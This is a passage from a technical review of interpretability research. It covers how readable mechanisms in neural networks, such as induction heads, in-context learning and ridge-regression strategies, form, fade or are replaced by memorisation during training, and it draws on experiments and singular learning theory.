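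A single unit that must store an on or off state shows why. Suppose that at each step its activation changes from $x$ to $\sigma(H(x - \tfrac{1}{2}))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $H$ is the strength of the weight. With $H = 8$, a unit that starts at 1 settles near 0.98, and one that starts at 0 settles near 0.02. With $H = 3$, they reach 0.52 and 0.48 after ten steps and continue to converge. The two states stay distinct only if $H$ is greater than 4, because otherwise the function is too shallow at its midpoint to keep them apart.

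Omlin and Giles proved that a simple algorithm can set the weights of a sparse network so that its states remain stable on strings of any length. Each connection in their network responds to a combination of the current state and the next symbol. How strong the weights must be depends on the number of states.

The proof shows that the states remain stable while a network with fixed weights reads a string. It doesn't guarantee that they would survive further training. In the one-unit example, weight decay could reduce $H$ from 8 to below 4 if the training strings were too short for the difference to affect the loss. The network would then stop following the rule on long strings, but the rule would not have spread over more units.

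### Training a network that is already perfect

More recent work on recurrent networks comes closer to testing the conjecture. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built a small network by hand to process strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. It keeps a running count and worked for every length they tested, up to 1,500 of each letter. The best network they trained on the task first failed at 73. They found that the hand-built network was not at a minimum of the usual training loss, even when they added a penalty on the squared or absolute values of the weights.

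Training pushes the network away from the exact rule because a finite sample never matches the true frequencies exactly. The perfect network predicts the true probabilities, so a network that also fits the sample's chance deviations gets a slightly lower training loss. In the linear networks of the previous section, by contrast, a readable arrangement and its rotations had the same loss.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started from perfect networks for six small languages and continued to optimise them under different objectives. One objective, minimum description length (MDL), adds the number of bits needed to write down the network to the number needed to encode the data using it. A weight of 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes more bits to write down than a weight of 1/10, even though it is smaller.

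Gradient descent cannot optimise this objective, so Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes networks and keeps those that score best. For the language of correctly matched parentheses, where the results were typical, the perfect network takes 113 bits to write down.

| Objective | Bits, changing weights only | Test loss above optimum | Bits, changing structure too | Test loss above optimum |
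|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDL | 113 | 0.1% | 113 | 0.1% |
| Penalty on absolute values | 259 | 1.1% | 753 | 7.5% |
| Penalty on squares | 408 | 1.2% | 1,140 | 10.7% |
| No penalty | 355 | 1.3% | 353 | 15.1% |

In a separate experiment, they trained the perfect networks for three of the languages by gradient descent, with either standard penalty or no penalty. The networks again moved away from the perfect solution and did worse on test data.

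This is a fair test of whether a specific training pressure preserves a rule, but it is weaker evidence for dispersal. Where the test loss rose, the network no longer computed quite the same rule. The number of bits can also grow without the rule spreading to other units. For example, a weight that drifts from 1 to 0.97 takes more bits to write down. MDL also didn't always preserve the original network. For strings with two kinds of bracket, it shortened a 579-bit network to 327 bits, and the shorter network had a test loss 2 percent above the optimum.

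### Inserting algorithms into transformers

In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) put known algorithms into GPT-2-large, an older language model. They first compiled a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so they knew what each direction in its residual stream meant. They then trained GPT-2-large to do the same task, while a second term in the loss made part of its residual stream match the small transformer's. A third term kept GPT-2-large's predictions on ordinary text close to the original model's. During training, they also swapped the rest of the residual stream between examples, which discouraged the model from using it.

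The program's variables were readable afterwards, and adding noise to them harmed performance much more than adding noise in random directions. The model scored 98.5 percent on strings of brackets three times as long as those in training, compared with 88.6 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. But it had not fully acquired the algorithms, since it scored 0.9 percent on four-digit sums, compared with 6.6 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and Soto kept the matching term on throughout, so their experiment doesn't show whether the variables would stay readable without it.

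Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent write algorithms directly into two small language models as new attention heads and neurons. One of these algorithms multiplies numbers of up to 20 digits using 100 heads and 6,252 neurons. A gate multiplies the new components' output by exactly zero unless the input looks like a multiplication problem. On more than a million tokens of unrelated text, the modified model made exactly the same predictions as the original. Rivadeneira Quintero didn't train either model after the insertion.

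Such a model would be a good test of dispersal because every component of the rule is known at the start. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would probably not change the module's weights, apart from any weight decay, because a gate fixed at zero also blocks the gradient. The module could still fail if fine-tuning changed the signals it reads from the rest of the model. Fine-tuning on multiplication problems would open the gates, so training could spread the calculation into the original heads and neurons. Ablating the module at successive checkpoints would then show how much of the calculation had moved outside it.

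## In-context learning that appears and then fades

Networks can also learn a readable mechanism on their own and later stop using it. The best-studied case involves two ways of answering a question. Suppose a prompt states the invented fact that a wug is a kind of boat and then includes a question about wugs. A language model can answer correctly only by using the prompt. This is in-context learning, in which a network uses new information in its input without changing its weights. If the question is instead about the capital of France, the model can use associations stored in its weights during training, which is in-weights learning.

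### How an induction head works

The simplest in-context learning depends on a circuit built around an induction head, a kind of attention head that Elhage and colleagues identified in 2021. Suppose the input is "K 7 M 2 K". The circuit predicts "7" in three steps:

1. A head in an early layer, the previous-token head, copies each token to the position after it. The position of "7" now holds both its own token and the information that "K" came before it.
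2. At the final "K", the induction head in a later layer compares the current token with this stored information. The position of "7" matches, so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies "7" from that position to the output, which makes "7" the likeliest prediction.

The rule is to predict whatever followed the current token last time. It works even if "K" and "7" never occurred together in training.

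Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, measure how closely a head fits this description by using a list of $s$ random tokens followed by the same list again. The head's score is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the share of attention that goes from the second copy of token $i$ to the token that followed the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1.

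### Losing the ability while the loss falls

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can fade even when it would be enough to solve the whole training task. They used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight labelled drawings, followed by a query drawing whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, and three showed one other character.

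Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can either find a matching drawing in the sequence and copy its label or memorise the label of every character. Both strategies give the right answer on every training sequence.

Two tests distinguish them. In the in-context test, the sequence shows only two characters, randomly relabelled 0 and 1, so memorised labels are useless and guessing is right half the time. In the in-weights test, none of the eight drawings shows the query's character, so the network has no matching drawing whose label it can copy.

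Singh and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 1,600 characters for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the in-context test rose to a peak and then declined, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout, so it did not show that the network was losing an ability. Stephanie Chan and colleagues had used the same setup in 2022 but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. They had seen in-context learning fade in other setups, for example when some training sequences contained no match for the query, though those sequences force the network to memorise.

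The effect was robust. Deeper networks kept the ability no more reliably than shallow ones. Wider networks and networks trained on more characters lost it more slowly. Adding drawings of each character raised the peak but made the decline steeper. When some characters were much more common than others, in-context learning peaked later and declined slowly, but it never appeared when the imbalance was extreme.

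Singh and colleagues also replaced the drawings with word embeddings from LLaMa, a family of language models. In-context learning did not always emerge, but whenever it did, it later faded. They suggest that nobody had documented this in large language models because natural text contains many different words, most of them rare, and both properties delay the fading.

L2 regularisation, a form of weight decay, counteracted the fading. As Singh and colleagues increased its strength, the decline became shallower and then stopped appearing within their training runs, and in-weights learning faded instead. They concluded that the in-context circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does. At strengths above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, but in-weights accuracy never rose, so the penalty was probably too strong for the network to learn properly.

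Weight decay favours the readable mechanism here because the alternative uses larger weights, whereas in the linear networks discussed earlier it did not distinguish between a readable arrangement and its rotations. Applying weight decay only to the image encoder or only to the MLP layers (the blocks of neurons between attention layers) reduced the fading, but applying it only to the attention layers did not stop it. Earlier research had located memorised facts in MLP layers, so this result suggests that in-context learning fades because it competes with memorisation.

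These experiments vary a named pressure, as a fair test of the conjecture should, but they measure only which strategy the network uses, so they can't show whether the old circuit spread out, moved or disappeared.

### What takes over

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the effect in a network small enough to analyze in detail. The network has two layers with eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. Each sequence contains two labelled drawings and a query, taken from a set of 12,800 characters, most of which are rotated or flipped versions of others.

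By the end of training, the network has memorised which label belongs to the query, but it can use this knowledge only to choose between labels that appear in the sequence. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When the correct label doesn't appear in the sequence, the network almost never produces it (0.08 percent of the time, compared with 0.008 percent by chance). When the correct label does appear, even next to the wrong drawing, the network ranks it above the other label 98.7 percent of the time.

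Suppose that in training, character X always has the label 24, Y has 25 and Z has 26. The query is X.

| Labelled drawings in the sequence | Answer from in-context learning | Answer from context-constrained in-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25 (as in training) | 24 | 24 |
| X 0, Y 1 | 0 | a guess |
| Y 24, Z 26 | a guess | 24 |
| X 25, Y 24 (labels swapped) | 25 | 24 |

The two strategies lead to opposite outputs when the labels are swapped. The network's output was mostly 25 early in training and 24 at the end. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted from one to the other.

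The change took place almost entirely in the first layer. During the in-context phase, some of its heads acted as previous-token heads and copied each drawing to the position of the label that followed it. Heads in the second layer compared the query with these copies and attended to the label whose drawing matched. Later, the first-layer heads at a label's position attended to the label itself instead of the drawing before it. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads converted each label into something like a typical drawing of its character, though they could not verify this directly. The second layer could then make the same comparison as before, but the drawing next to the label would no longer matter.

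They tested this account by combining weights from different checkpoints. Replacing each checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training barely changed the network's behaviour at any checkpoint after the first sharp improvement. When they instead kept the first layer fixed from some point on and let the second layer change as it had in the original training run, the network's behaviour stopped changing at that point. Both strategies therefore use the induction heads in the second layer.

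Ablations confirm that the final strategy still depends on the first layer. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, which the query is matched against, lowers accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 percent, where 50 percent is chance. Removing its contribution to the values, the content that the heads copy, lowers accuracy to 59.3 percent. A one-layer network can learn the same final strategy, so the dependence on two layers makes more sense if the strategy reuses parts of the in-context circuit.

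This counts as replacement because the network's answers change where the two rules disagree. On ordinary training sequences, however, the second-layer heads attend to the correct label both before and after the switch, so a researcher who examined them at the end of training could wrongly conclude that the original explanation still held.

The new strategy also seems to be more distributed than the old one. The network has to store 12,800 associations between characters and labels in eight small second-layer heads, and Singh and colleagues found preliminary evidence that it does so in superposition. The heads behave alike on average but differ on individual sequences. Making one head's attention more selective improves its accuracy when the other heads are switched off, but often makes the network perform worse when they are on. A researcher who only counted components might therefore conclude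 that the original rule had dispersed, when the network had stopped following it.

### Why the losing strategy appears first

Singh and colleagues argue that in-context learning appears, even though the network ends up preferring another strategy, because the two strategies help each other early in training. They call this "coopetition". To test it, they shuffled the labels between sequences so that only in-context learning could solve the task. A new network trained on this data learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when they gave it the original network's second layer, taken from the end of training, and kept that layer fixed.

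That second layer might have been useful only because the original network had used in-context learning earlier. To rule this out, the researchers took second layers from a network trained on data that only the final strategy could solve. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still enabled in-context learning, while earlier and later ones did not. The final strategy does not depend on in-context learning. When the researchers stopped first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the final strategy developed almost as usual.

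Singh and colleagues also retrained the network from the same starting weights, but without the three first-layer heads that had carried the in-context strategy. In-context learning still appeared, slightly later and using other heads. Different heads can therefore carry the strategy even when the network and its initial weights are otherwise the same.

They summarise these interactions in a small mathematical model. Gradient descent adjusts four vectors, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, towards target values marked with asterisks, using the loss

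$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu_1\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only if all three of its vectors are right. The vector $a$ represents the first layer in its in-context role, and $d$ represents it in its later role. Both strategies share $b$ and $c$, which represent the second layer. The last term penalises the network for keeping both $a$ and $d$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this competition.

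The constant $\mu_1$ makes the final strategy better in the long run. Singh and colleagues set both $\mu_1$ and $\alpha$ to 0.1 and scaled the errors so that a strategy the network hasn't learned at all has an error of about 1. If the network has mastered in-context learning and $d$ is zero, the loss is about $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. If it has mastered the final strategy and $a$ is zero, the loss is 0.

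In their simulations, $a$ has 20 entries and $d$ has 160, which makes $d$ slower to learn. The in-context strategy therefore forms first, training $b$ and $c$ along the way. Then $d$ catches up, and the competition term pushes $a$ back to zero. The final strategy also briefly got worse in the simulation while in-context learning formed. Singh and colleagues then checked the transformer's loss curves and found a similar dip.

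With $\mu_1 = 0$, both strategies can reach zero loss, and the network keeps the one it learns faster. This suggested a way to preserve in-context learning, which normally requires matching two different drawings of the same character, whereas the final strategy compares a drawing with a label that never varies. Singh and colleagues removed in-context learning's disadvantage by making the matching drawing in the sequence identical to the query. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, although the ordinary version of that network hadn't fully lost it by the end of the run either.

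In-context learning therefore persisted without a penalty to protect it, once the alternative no longer had a lower loss. This counts against a version of the conjecture in which readable mechanisms need constant support. But Singh and colleagues tracked the network's answers, not how many heads produced them, so the circuit could have spread across more heads without their noticing. Their long-run results also come mainly from networks without MLP layers. When they added MLP layers and used five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and then returned.

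### A race between separate circuits

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains fading without relying on components shared by in-context learning and memorisation. The paper studies a network with one attention layer followed by an MLP that must give each item one of two labels. A simplified version treats the two components as independent. The attention layer copies the label of the matching item, the MLP recalls memorised labels, and the network adds the results.

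Each component learns from whatever errors remain. If the MLP memorises everything first, the attention layer has nothing left to learn from. With many items, memorisation takes longer and in-context learning develops first. In the experiments, the switch to in-context learning was sharp and occurred at about 10,000 items. Networks near that threshold usually learned one strategy or the other, depending on their initial weights.

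Once in-context learning has formed, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L} \approx c_3 e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda_w w^2}{2}$$

where $w$ is how strongly the copied label affects the answer, $\lambda_w$ is the strength of the penalty on $w$, and $c_3$ measures how much the MLP still has to memorise. Memorisation continues but slows drastically, because the factor $e^{-w}$ makes the remaining errors very small.

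The best value of $w$ satisfies $we^w = c_3/\lambda_w$. If $\lambda_w$ is 0.001, $w$ is about 5.2 when $c_3$ is 1, about 0.57 when $c_3$ is 0.001, and about 0.01 when $c_3$ is 0.00001. As memorisation makes copying less useful, the penalty gradually turns the copying circuit off. The circuit weakens in place, but the simplified model couldn't have shown dispersal because it represents the circuit's strength with a single number.

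Without a penalty, $w$ keeps growing and in-context learning never fades. In Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, it faded only when they penalised the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights. This conflicts with the 2023 experiments, in which in-context learning faded without a penalty and a penalty on all weights preserved it. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a single penalty can affect the circuits of a larger network in ways that are hard to separate. Later work by Singh and colleagues better explains fading without a penalty, since the final strategy in their experiments can reach a lower loss.

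*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the amount of data. In its theory, a gate selects either an in-weights or an in-context predictor for each input, depending on which makes smaller errors. The in-weights predictor improves each time the same item appears. With ten possible labels, its excess loss is roughly 0.21 after 100 examples of an item and 0.004 after 10,000. The in-context predictor keeps making some errors however long training lasts, because some of its attention always goes to irrelevant examples. The network therefore uses in-context learning for rare items at first, but eventually it has trained on enough examples of them to memorise their labels.

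Chan and colleagues' experiments with small transformers fit this account. In-context learning weakened as the training set grew, sooner for common classes than for rare ones. When they doubled the noise in the inputs, memorisation became harder and in-context learning did not fade even with about a million examples. They trained a separate network for each dataset size, so these results don't show how a single network changes over time. They acknowledge that their theory does not settle the original case, in which both strategies could in principle do equally well.

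These explanations may apply to different networks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) argues that competition with memorisation can look like a race in some settings and like a limit on the network's capacity in others. Shared induction heads can't fully explain fading, because *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) finds it in a one-layer transformer that never forms them. That paper attributes the fading to a trade-off between loss and complexity.

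### Evidence from natural text

When a language model trains on ordinary text, copying continues to reduce its loss. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that an induction head's rule correctly predicts 31.7 percent of the tokens. They then trained a second model, excluding those tokens from the loss. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model repeated random sequences with 93.7 percent accuracy, compared with 13.3 percent for the second model. A control model, trained excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens, reached 93.5 percent.

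This is good evidence that induction heads form under pressure from repetition in text. The ordinary model was still much better at copying when training ended, after 41.7 billion tokens. But Şahin and colleagues removed that pressure from the start, so their experiment doesn't show what happens to induction heads that have already formed. There is also correlational evidence that some induction heads in language models later turn into other kinds of head.

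Copying is only one kind of in-context learning. In another kind, a model shown the pairs "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing" can complete "Egypt" with "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt. On 34 such tasks, with prompts that never contained the answer, the model trained without the copying signal averaged 22.1 percent and the ordinary model averaged 15.1 percent. A language model that lost its induction heads could therefore keep its other in-context abilities.

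Memorised information can override a prompt in a real language model. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live. They then told it that one of these people lived in an imaginary city and asked where the person lived. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the fine-tuned one sometimes gave the memorised city. Fine-tuning therefore changed which source the model relied on for those people, but the experiment does not show a general loss of in-context learning.

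In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) report the clearest case of fading in models trained on natural text. They studied what they call structural in-context learning, which must work even for words the model has never seen. For instance, a reader of "the gluck is wug" can tell from position alone that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. They examined checkpoints of the MultiBERTs, language models that learn to fill in missing words, and replaced the noun and adjective in such sentences with random embeddings. A probe on the seventh layer could distinguish nouns from adjectives early in training, but its accuracy later fell to chance. They report the same pattern in Pythia-1.4B, which predicts the next word.

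A related shift appeared in sentences such as "The happy is dog", where a word's position suggests a different class from its usual one. Early in training, the probe classified these words more by position, and later more by their usual class. This looks like replacement again, but Anand and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary sentences, where a word's identity usually reveals its class. As the model's training made word identity more informative, the probe could have come to rely on it even if information about position was still present. The fall to chance is therefore weaker evidence about the model itself than an ablation would be.

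L2 regularisation did not preserve structural in-context learning, but active forgetting did in a small transformer on an artificial version of the task. Active forgetting repeatedly resets the word embeddings during training, so memorised information about individual words can't build up in them and the network has to use the structure of the sentence.

Anand and colleagues also tried stopping the resets partway through training. With suitable settings, the network used memorised information for common words but still handled unfamiliar ones almost perfectly, so the ability the resets had produced lasted at least until the end of the run. They chose the settings that gave the best results and measured accuracy, so it is unclear how long the ability would last or whether the same components still produced it.

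## A regression rule that gives way to memorised tasks

In-context learning can also give way to memorisation in a regression problem. Both strategies are exact formulas there, so researchers can measure how closely a network follows each one. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a setup that Raventós and colleagues designed in 2023. Each sequence contains 16 pairs, each with an input $x$ (eight random numbers) and an output $y$. The output is $t^\top x$ plus noise with a variance of 0.125, where $t$ is a hidden list of eight weights called the task. The network has to predict each $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs, so it has to infer the task from the context.

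Carroll and colleagues drew $M$ tasks from a Gaussian distribution and generated every training sequence from one of them. They trained 23 models with values of $M$ from 1 to 32,768 ($2^{15}$), plus one that received a new task with every sequence, which makes $M$ infinite. All were two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters. They started from the same weights and trained for 150,000 steps without weight decay.

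### Two formulas for the same task

The general strategy is ridge regression, which estimates the task as

$$\hat t = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the inputs and outputs seen so far and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The $\sigma^2$ term pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, the centre of the distribution the tasks came from. No predictor does better when every sequence has a new task.

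The memorising strategy takes a weighted average of the $M$ training tasks:

$$\hat t = \frac{\sum_m w_m t_m}{\sum_m w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - t_m^\top x_j\right)^2\right)$$

A task gets a large weight $w_m$ if it fits the earlier pairs well. Weighting the tasks this way gives the best possible predictor when $M$ is finite, because every sequence comes from one of those tasks.

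Suppose inputs have one dimension instead of eight, and the training tasks are 1 and $-1$. After one pair, with $x=1$ and $y=0.7$, ridge regression estimates the task as 0.62, while the memorising formula gives almost exactly 1, which is probably right. Now suppose a new task, 2, produces two pairs with $x=1$ and $y=2$. Ridge regression gives 1.88, but the memorising formula still gives 1, because it cannot give an answer outside the range of the tasks it has stored.

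Ridge regression is also much shorter to write down. Its formula does not depend on the training tasks, whereas the memorising formula needs eight stored numbers per task, or 1,024 when $M$ is 128. A network gains less by memorising as $M$ grows, because a larger set of tasks covers the Gaussian distribution more densely.

### Approaching ridge regression and leaving it

Carroll and colleagues tested each model throughout training on sequences from new tasks. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the loss on these sequences fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorising formula. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this pattern in 2024. It resembles the fading of in-context classification. With 362 or more tasks, the loss reached that of ridge regression and stayed there.

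| Training tasks ($M$) | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge regression |

To see how the models changed during training, Carroll and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They ran every checkpoint on the same 512 sequences, all from a task that every finite training set included, and recorded all 16 predictions for each sequence. Each checkpoint was therefore a point with 8,192 coordinates. With 2,203 checkpoints per model, there were about 53,000 points in total.

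The two leading directions accounted for 27.5 percent of the variation. The first roughly tracked progress through training. The second separated ridge regression from memorising, although the researchers hadn't put either formula into the analysis. Plotted along these two directions, models with few tasks moved straight towards their memorising formula. As $M$ increased, the paths bent further towards ridge regression before turning away. Above the threshold, they ended at ridge regression.

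The map shows that the models changed their answers on familiar tasks too. The third, fourth and fifth predictions in a sequence contributed most to the second direction. When making these predictions, the network has seen only two to four pairs, too few to determine eight weights, so prior knowledge of the tasks makes a large difference. The map should be read with some caution, because this kind of analysis produces curves with turning points even for a random walk. Carroll and colleagues trusted the turns because they coincided with the lowest loss on new tasks.

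This is another case of replacement, but Carroll and colleagues compared only outputs, so their experiment can't show whether a ridge regression circuit spread out before the model stopped using it.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues use singular learning theory to try to explain why a network would learn ridge regression first if memorising gives a lower loss. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights, then concentrates it on the weights that fit well as it sees more data. A region of weights receives more probability when its best weights fit better and when more of their neighbours fit nearly as well.

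After $n$ examples, a set of weights keeps a substantial share of the probability only if its loss is within about $1/n$ of the best loss in the region. The volume of such weights shrinks roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$. A region whose best loss is $L$ therefore has a probability proportional to about $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives a score, called the free energy, and the region with the lower score is more probable:

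$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For a network with two weights $a$ and $b$ and the loss $a^2+b^2$, the weights whose loss is within $1/n$ of the minimum form a disc with an area of $\pi/n$, so $\lambda$ is 1. If the loss is $a^2$, then $b$ is free, and the disc becomes a strip whose width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. For a network with $d$ weights, $\lambda$ is $d/2$ when the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum. Redundant weights lower $\lambda$, so it acts as a measure of how many parameters a solution actually uses.

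Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and a $\lambda$ of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.29 and a $\lambda$ of 60. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution scores about 3,092 and the complex one 3,453, so the simple one, with the lower score, is far more probable. With 100,000 examples, the scores are about 30,115 and 29,691, so the complex one is more probable. The switch happens near $n = 54{,}500$, where the accumulated difference in loss, $0.01n$, equals the difference in complexity, $50\log n$. Halving the loss difference to 0.005 would delay the switch to about 116,700 examples. If the losses were equal, the switch would never happen, and as *Patterning* (2026) puts it, the coefficient alone would determine which algorithm the learner favours.

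Carroll and colleagues explain their results as a tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. With very few tasks, memorising is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network memorises without first learning ridge regression. With an intermediate number, memorising is more accurate but more complex, so the network learns ridge regression first and then switches to memorising. With many tasks, memorising is much more complex and barely more accurate, so ridge regression lasts at least until training ends.

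The coefficient $\lambda$ does not measure how readable a solution is. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes it as unaffected by a change of coordinates, so in the linear network discussed earlier, a layer with one feature per unit has the same loss and the same $\lambda$ as a rotated copy of that layer. The theory can help explain why a network stops following a simple rule, but it does not predict whether the network will keep the rule in separate units or spread it out.

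### Measuring the coefficient

Nobody can compute $\lambda$ exactly for a transformer, so Carroll and colleagues estimated it by sampling weights near the trained ones:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

$w^*$ stands for the trained weights, and $\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]$ is the average loss of the sampled weights $w$. The sampler starts at $w^*$. At each step it moves slightly down the slope of the loss, adds random noise and applies a weak pull back towards $w^*$. If it can move far in many directions without raising the loss, the estimate is low. The factor $n\beta$ acts as the effective amount of data. Carroll and colleagues set it to 30, so if the sampled weights had an average loss 0.5 higher than the trained ones, the estimate would be 15. They ran eight samplers for 4,000 steps each and discarded the first 2,500.

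The estimates mostly followed the expected trend. For models that ended up memorising, the coefficient rose with $M$ and overtook the coefficient for ridge regression at about the point where the transient phase began to appear. It levelled off above 32 tasks, although storing more tasks should take more parameters. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these models only approximated the memorising formula. The estimates for the smallest values of $M$ are less reliable because the samplers had not fully settled.

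These figures come from different models at the end of training. Following a single model as it switches is a more direct test. For some of the lower intermediate values of $M$, the estimate jumped at about the step when the model began to move away from ridge regression, as the explanation requires. For higher intermediate values, the jump was smaller or absent. The coefficient fell late in training in nearly all the models, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this fall may have hidden the jump.

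### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

The largest gap in the explanation is that it relies on a theory of Bayesian inference, while the networks were trained with the Adam optimiser, which follows one path through the space of weights. Carroll and colleagues treated the number of training steps as if it were the amount of data $n$, and they claim only that some similar principle, still unknown, seems to govern ordinary training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise states that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls the connection conjectural.

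It has some mathematical support. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses gradient descent with added random noise and finds a pull towards regions where more directions are free. This resembles the noise-driven drift towards silent units that Ratzon and colleagues observed. But the result concerns solutions with equal loss, whereas the transient phase depends on a difference in loss.

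Carroll and colleagues also assume that smaller terms in the free energy cancel out, which may not hold when $n$ is small. They measure the complexity of ridge regression in models that kept using it, but a model that later stops using it may implement it differently.

In theory, models should eventually switch to memorising for any finite $M$, because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$. But the models trained on 362 or more tasks stayed with ridge regression. They may have lacked the capacity to memorise so many tasks, or needed more training. They may also have become less able to change late in training, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference here. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that capacity matters, but Carroll and colleagues reached no firm conclusion.

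### Later tests of the explanation

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns the trade-off into a numerical prediction. Its authors measured complexity by compressing the code and data needed to run each formula. After $N$ training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K^{\beta}$$

where $\Delta L$ is the loss that memorising saves and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is its extra complexity, rescaled by the exponent $\beta$. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the model to a few training runs. With only these three constants, it accounted for an average of 97 percent of the variance in the transformers' outputs on linear regression. This is strong evidence for the trade-off as a description of behaviour.

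According to this equation, the time until memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, and the experiments confirmed this. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, halving $\Delta L$ would quadruple the time. In a related task about drawing balls from urns, networks trained on many urns were still moving slowly towards memorising. The networks that seemed to keep the general rule permanently may therefore not have been trained long enough to lose it.

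*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies a similar switch and attributes it to the amount of data per task, though capacity affects where it occurs. Widening the network from 32 to 512 units moved the switch from about 32 tasks to about 390. In Carroll and colleagues' experiments, each task generated about 1.2 million training sequences when $M$ was 128 but about 424,000 when it was 362.

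*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* provides the missing evidence about circuits, using two-layer transformers trained on sequences from $K$ random Markov chains, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. An induction-head circuit carries out the general rule, which is to predict whatever tended to follow the current symbol earlier in the sequence. The memorising rule is to recognise which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence. For $K$ between about 94 and 7,000, the general rule appeared first and later gave way to the memorising rule.

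The researchers ablated one connection at a time and found that both circuits use first-layer attention to the previous symbol. The circuits differ mainly in the second layer, which attends to matching positions while the network follows the general rule. Once the network has memorised the chains, the second layer attends to the whole sequence instead and averages the evidence into a summary of which chain is present. When the researchers transplanted this summary from one sequence into another, the network made predictions for the wrong chain. So the second layer's attention spread out because a new circuit had replaced the old one, not because the old rule had dispersed.

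In the same experiments, slowing only the induction circuit's learning doubled the number of chains at which the general rule first appeared. The slowdown changed neither the loss nor the complexity of the competing solutions, so the trade-off alone doesn't determine whether a network ever finds the general rule. That also depends partly on which circuit forms faster. As the number of chains, $K$, approached 7,000, the time until memorising took over grew as $(7{,}000-K)^{-2}$, so halving the distance to that limit quadrupled the time. The researchers hypothesise that beyond the limit the network can't store the chains and keeps the general rule indefinitely.

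### An explanation without circuits

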